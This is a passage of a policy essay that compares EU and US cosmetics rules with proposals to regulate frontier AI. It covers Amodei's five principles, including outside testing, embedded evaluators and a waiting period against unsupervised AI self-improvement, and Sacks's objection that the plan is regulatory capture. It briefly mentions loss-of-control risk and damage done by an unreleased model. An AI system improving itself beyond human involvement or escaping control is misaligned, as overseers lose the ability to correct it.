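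Delay would be a greater problem for AI than for cosmetics, at least if approval took nearly as long. A model that waited a year for approval might be out of date by the time it was released, and if every update needed approval, developers could not fix a model quickly. But a regulator would mostly be delaying commercial benefits, and a review limited to a few severe risks could take only weeks.

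### EU cosmetics law as a middle design

Monitoring and approval are not the only choices. The European Union does not generally approve cosmetics, but it asks much more of companies before the first sale than the United States does. Under its Cosmetics Regulation, which has applied in full since 2013, a company must do the following before it puts a product on the market:

- have a qualified assessor, such as a toxicologist or pharmacist, examine the product and sign a safety report;
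- put that report in a file with the product's description, manufacturing method and evidence for its claims;
- notify the product through an EU-wide online portal, which national authorities can consult and poison centers can use to treat patients.

The company doesn't have to wait for an answer, so an official who objects to the notified product has to act after it is on sale. For products containing certain nanomaterials, though, the company must give six months' notice. The EU also bans well over a thousand substances from cosmetics and permits only listed colorants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters. Sunscreen is a cosmetic in Europe, so a new filter must be added to the list, but new lotions made with it don't need individual approval.

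The biggest difference from MoCRA is that a European authority can ask to see a company's safety file without suspecting serious harm. An American company must also have evidence of safety, but the FDA can demand it only if it already suspects such harm. The European safety report must also include the available data on the product's undesirable effects and stay up to date. In Europe, 21,000 complaints to a company in Guthy-Renker's position would belong in a file that an inspector could open on an ordinary visit. European distributors must report serious reactions too, while shops usually have no such duty under MoCRA.

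This design would not stop every dangerous product. The company employs or pays the assessor, and an assessment is only as reliable as its tests. The Dutch regulator ordered Claire's to remove makeup from its shops over asbestos (a finding the company disputed), even though products sold in the Netherlands need a safety report. If the regulator was right, either the assessor had missed the contamination or that batch of talc was worse than the one assessed.

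An AI version might require a developer to have a qualified outsider assess a model against a list of severe risks, to notify the government before release, and to keep the full evidence open to inspection. California's SB 53 already requires something like the notification, but it doesn't require the outside assessment or that the full evidence be open to inspection.

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggests in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) that the FDA's premarket notification for medical devices could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems. Such notification would allow some oversight and could reduce harm, but it might also slow development. It is stricter than European notification for cosmetics, because the FDA reviews the notification and generally has to clear the device before the company can sell it.

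Notification would give a regulator the knowledge to interpret later reports. The FDA lacked that knowledge when the first letters about WEN arrived. But notification would not be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first day, because the regulator might not have finished reading the file by then.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something much closer to approval on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He does want the leading companies to slow down, and he sets out five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in some detail:

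1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
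3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. This is meant to prevent a process in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

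*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens if the government does nothing. Under drug law, a company cannot sell a drug without approval. Amodei asks for a power to block, which suggests that a company could go ahead after completing the tests unless officials objected. He also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company would still need the tests, so the difference from a license might be small in practice.

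Neither ordinary approval nor monitoring after release covers a model that its developer never means to release, like the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. The plan would cover such a model because its rules apply from the start of training. An embedded evaluator might also have connected the warning in May with the trouble in July, although OpenAI's own staff did not.

Amodei says that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). MoCRA took the same approach to lawsuits but not to state rules. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, agrees with Amodei on both points but is much less impressed by Anthropic's claim to lead the industry by example, because he considers even its safety practices "woefully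 inadequate".

### Sacks's objection

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the large companies it was supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can afford. He argued that they would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building.

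Fixed compliance costs do burden small developers more than large ones. If an assessment costs $2 million (an invented figure), it adds almost nothing to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train but doubles the cost of one that took $2 million. The AI Now Institute, which agrees with Sacks on little else, also says that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition between drug companies, and it worries about staff moving between the agency and the industry. Whatever Amodei's motives, Anthropic would probably gain from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford.

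But the objection applies to a plan that covers all models, and Amodei's covers only frontier ones. The disagreement is partly about which models count as frontier. In October Sacks criticized an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

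He is right that a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, training a model at the threshold would cost a quarter as much after four years, and many more companies could afford it. Congress could let an agency raise the threshold, or it could add a revenue test like the one in SB 53. MoCRA similarly excuses most small cosmetics companies from registration but still requires them to report serious injuries.

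However, size is not a reliable guide to danger. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of most safeguards. MoCRA requires even a tiny maker of tattoo ink to register, because its product goes under the skin. A comparable rule for AI would exempt a small company's customer-service bot but not a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. To apply it, someone would have to test small models for a few dangerous abilities, and Sacks would presumably object to that cost too unless the government paid.

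Congress has not acted on any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats.
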